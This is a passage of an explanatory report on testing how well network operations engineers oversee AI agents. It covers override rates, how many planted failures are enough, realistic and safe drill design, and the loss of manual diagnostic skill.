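The override rate (44 of 200, or 22%, in this example) is the easiest figure to collect in live operation because nobody has to know whether the AI was right. The IT services company Wipro makes it a key target for autonomous networks and treats persistent disagreement from engineers as a sign that the AI agents need retraining.

Two operations centres can have the same override rate and very different results. These invented figures are for 1,000 AI outputs at each centre:

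| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs that engineers rejected | 36 | 42 |
| Correct outputs that engineers rejected | 14 | 8 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs that engineers followed | 4 | 158 |

Two centres can have the same 5% override rate for different reasons. Centre A has a good model and attentive engineers, while Centre B has a poor model and engineers who follow most of its errors. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell them apart, and Centre B's rate could fall further as its engineers pay less attention.

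A high override rate is also ambiguous, because the model may be poor or engineers may distrust it after one bad night. If distrust is the cause, retraining the model on every override would teach it to avoid some correct answers. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, but setting a target would encourage engineers to change their decisions to meet it.

### How many planted failures are enough

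Suppose engineers catch all 20 planted failures. If their true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

If the engineers catch all 20 planted failures, they could still be missing up to about 14% of failures, at 95% confidence. If they miss one of the 20, that upper limit rises to about 22%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, they would need to catch 59 planted failures in a row, or 299 to show that it is below 1%.

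Results for each kind of failure are even less certain. If the 20 failures include four of each kind, catching all four harmful actions is consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%. A small operations centre should probably concentrate on wrong causes and harmful actions, and use the other kinds mainly to find faults in the screens. The calculation also assumes independent results, so testing one engineer on all 20 failures reveals little about the rest of the team.

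### Realism and engineers who expect a test

Engineers in a simulator know that someone is watching for mistakes, so they may check every output, as most of the graders in the workshops by Faas and colleagues did at first. They are therefore likely to catch more AI failures in a simulator than in normal work.

Making AI errors rarer makes a test more realistic, but it also takes more of engineers' time. If 10% of the AI's outputs are wrong and each output takes four minutes to assess, showing engineers 60 errors takes 40 hours of their combined time. At a more realistic 2%, it takes 200 hours. A network operator could use the higher rate in simulators and plant occasional errors on real shifts to see whether engineers still catch them. Simulator sessions should also run for well over 20 minutes, because by then participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator had become worse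 at noticing failures of automation whose reliability stayed constant.

Engineers should know that the drill programme exists, but not when the next drill will happen. The operator can check whether the planted errors are too easy by comparing them with real AI errors that audits find later. If engineers catch 90% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones, the drills need harder errors.

Drills can harm live service in at least two ways: an engineer may act on a planted error, or may dismiss a real failure as a drill. These rules reduce both risks:

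- The planted error appears only on the screen and never changes equipment or hides a real alarm.
- Engineers treat every alert as real until the person running the drill tells them otherwise.
- That person watches throughout and ends the drill before anyone sends a crew or changes the network, or as soon as a real serious incident begins.
- The software marks the drill in its logs afterwards, so that planted errors don't end up in training data or incident statistics.

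It would be safer to plant errors only on the screen of a shadow operator, like those at Alibaba, while the on-call engineer handles the real incident. The shadow operator would work with real data at a realistic pace, but under less pressure because no customer depends on the answer.

When an engineer misses a planted failure, the testers should find out why before they recommend training. An engineer who never saw the relevant reading needs a better screen, and one who was exhausted needs a different shift pattern. If managers use the results to punish individuals, engineers will probably put their effort into recognising when they are being tested.

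### Loss of manual skill between drills

After catching a failure, the engineer may have to work without the AI. Wipro expects command-line skill to become less central as engineers move from finding problems to reviewing the AI's conclusions. Within minutes of a fallback, they need that skill again and must find problems themselves, often during an outage.

No published study appears to have measured how quickly NOC engineers lose manual skills, so an operator has to use its own results to decide how often to run drills. It could have engineers diagnose replayed incidents of similar difficulty without AI, one, three and six months after their last manual drill. If the typical time to a correct diagnosis were 20 minutes after one month, 22 after three and 35 after six, a drill every three months would prevent most of the decline. The operator should also count wrong diagnoses, because an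 out-of-practice engineer may be just as fast but less accurate.

Some newer engineers may never have acquired these skills. At the Tokyo trade show, 44% of the topics that junior engineers raised with the chatbot were requests to explain technologies or commands. Asking such questions can be a good way to learn, but it doesn't show that an engineer could diagnose a fault alone. An operator should test this with the AI switched off before putting newer engineers on a night shift.
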